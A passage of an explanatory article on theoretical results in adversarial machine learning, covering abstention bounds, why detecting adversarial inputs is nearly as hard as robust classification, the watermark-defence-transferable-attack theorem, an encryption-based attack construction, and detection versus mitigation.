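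The inevitability results for robust error do not rule this out, because they concern a classifier that stays fixed while the attacker looks for its mistakes, whereas Rejectron determines where to abstain after the batch arrives.

The guarantee limits mistakes only as a share of the whole batch, so with b = 5% the learner may mislabel 5,000 of 100,000 inputs. An attacker who contributes 1,000 of those inputs could succeed with every one without violating the bound. The VC dimension d must also be small. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, getting b down to 10% would require d to be at most about 21, and neural networks have far larger VC dimensions.

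### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Abstaining on a suspicious image seems easier than labelling it correctly. In 2022 Florian Tramèr proved that it is nearly as hard when there is a limit on the size of the perturbation. Suppose a detector labels clean images correctly and, after any change of size up to c, returns either the right label or ω. This can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and withstands any change up to c/2:

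1. Take the received image z and search all images within c/2 of it.
2. Return the label of the first one on which the detector does not abstain.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within c/2 of z and the detector labels it. Every other image in the search is at most c from the original, so the detector cannot give it a wrong label. A detector that works for 80% of images at a radius of 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier that works for at least 80% at 4/255.

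The search is far too slow to run on real images, which is why detection is only "nearly" as hard as robust classification. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, also point out this inefficiency. The result is still useful for checking published claims. If a detector seems to do far better than the best robust classifiers at half the radius, either it implies a major advance in robust classification or the attacks in the test were too weak.

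The same check applies to the secret-code ensemble. If δ were high enough for a very large ensemble to withstand any number of queries, and that ensemble rarely abstained on clean images, then a highly robust classifier would exist at half the radius. Assuming such a high δ for every perturbation therefore amounts to assuming that this classifier exists, which may be true.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

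Głuch and colleagues consider all attackers within a computing budget, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit. Their inputs need not be small changes to existing images, but they must look natural, meaning that no observer within the budget can reliably tell them from ordinary data. Let e be the error rate that a learner can achieve on ordinary data. The three possibilities are:

- A watermark is a classifier with error at most e, together with a batch of natural-looking test inputs. Someone who trains from scratch gets at most a share 2e of the batch wrong. Someone who starts from the owner's classifier and has a smaller budget gets more than 2e wrong, so the owner can recognise a copy by its mistakes.
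- An adversarial defence is a classifier with error at most e, together with a detector. The detector accepts natural batches and flags any batch on which an attacker within the budget has raised the classifier's error above 7e.
- A transferable attack is a batch of natural-looking inputs on which every defender within the budget makes more than 2e errors.

Under the theorem, every classification task that a learner can solve with a budget S has at least one of a watermark, a defence and a transferable attack. The watermark withstands opponents with budgets below about √S / log S. The defence has a budget of about S and withstands attackers below the same limit. In the transferable attack, both sides have a budget of S. As a rule of thumb, a defender needs about the square of the attacker's budget. If a defence with that budget still fails, the task probably allows a transferable attack.

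The proof sets up a game between Alice, who tries to plant a watermark, and Bob, who tries to remove it or notice the test. Each side chooses among all circuits of a certain size, so the game is finite and has a value.

If Bob does well, his strategy gives a defence. He trains a classifier, runs his strategy on each incoming batch, and flags the batch if the strategy detects a test or if its answers differ too often from the classifier's.

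If Alice succeeds, no Bob with a small budget can answer her test inputs correctly, even with access to her classifier. If someone with a larger budget can answer them by training from scratch, she has a watermark; otherwise, she has a transferable attack.

The size is squared because the best strategies may need to choose at random among many circuits. About s·log s circuits of size s are enough to approximate such a strategy closely, and their total size is roughly s², ignoring logarithmic factors.

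The formal guarantees are weak. The defence accepts a natural batch with probability at least 13/24 and lets an attack through with probability at most 11/24. Tossing a coin would give 12/24 for both. The transferable attack has to beat each defender with probability only 3/24. The theorem guarantees each outcome only at some input sizes, and at least one outcome occurs at a third or more of them. The proof also appears to show only that the attack's inputs look natural to observers with the smaller budget, √S / log S, not to those with budget S.

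### An attack hidden by encryption

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues construct a task from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the examples are unencrypted points with their labels, and the rest have both the point and the label encrypted.

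The attacker studies about 1/e ordinary examples to locate the line to within about e. She then picks points very close to the line, encrypts them, and mixes them with ordinary random points in the usual proportion. The defender can still classify the encrypted points without decrypting them, but cannot see that they all lie near the line.

With a budget below about 1/e², the defender cannot locate the line precisely enough. In the proof outline, it mislabels a fraction of about 10e of the encrypted points, or 5e of the whole batch. For e = 1%, it mislabels about 5% of a batch that looks ordinary.

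In the formal version, the attacker has 1,000/e^1.3 gates and the defender has 1/(100e²), so the attacker's budget is smaller only when the error rate e is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. An encrypted answer can also take many valid forms, so this task is not the kind of classification task that the main theorem covers.

Głuch and colleagues also prove that every transferable attack involves some computational hardness. If such an attack exists, natural batches and attack batches come from two sources of data that differ greatly, yet no efficient observer can tell them apart. Cryptographers build on such pairs. The result does not apply to ordinary transfer attacks on photographs, because their images need not look natural to every efficient detector.

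If the correct rule comes from a class with a small VC dimension d, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The defender runs Rejectron and flags the whole batch if Rejectron abstains on more than a fraction 2e/3 of the inputs. This rules out a transferable attack against a defender with enough computing power. An attacker with a substitute model can still prepare a batch that the defender will flag, and honest users whose inputs are in that batch get no usable answers. The defence also needs a lot of data. For d = 10 and e = 1%, the formula in the proof requires more than 50 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size.

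### Flagging an attack or answering it

A defender who cannot recognise an attack might still be able to answer the attacker's inputs correctly. Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection, in which the defender flags a bad batch of inputs, with mitigation, in which the defender can also replace the model's answers with better ones. For mitigation, the defender may collect some fresh data after training that the attacker never sees.

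For classification, they prove that mitigation is possible exactly when detection is. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by comparing the new answers with the model's and flagging the batch if too many differ. Conversely, a defender who can detect can mitigate by returning the model's answers together with the flag. This counts as mitigation because their definition allows the defender to flag a batch, so unlike Tramèr's search, the method does not turn a detector into a classifier that answers every attacked image.

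Fresh data helps only if attacks do not transfer to the improved model. Gluch and Goldwasser state that mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack transfers from every model trained on the original amount of data to every model trained on the original and fresh data together. An attacker with a good substitute would try to produce such an attack.

The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Two good models may give different answers to the same input, so a difference no longer indicates an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task whose inputs have levels of difficulty. A valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher, and learning to answer level k takes about k examples. An attacker can feed a model's answers back into it until the inputs become too hard for it to answer. For a model trained on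 10,000 examples, this takes about 200 rounds.

If the model was trained on K examples, a defender can learn to answer these harder inputs from a number of fresh examples proportional to √K. But no efficient detector can recognise the harder inputs, because encryption hides their level. The proof relies on the security of this encryption, of digital signatures, and of short cryptographic proofs that reveal only that a statement is true.
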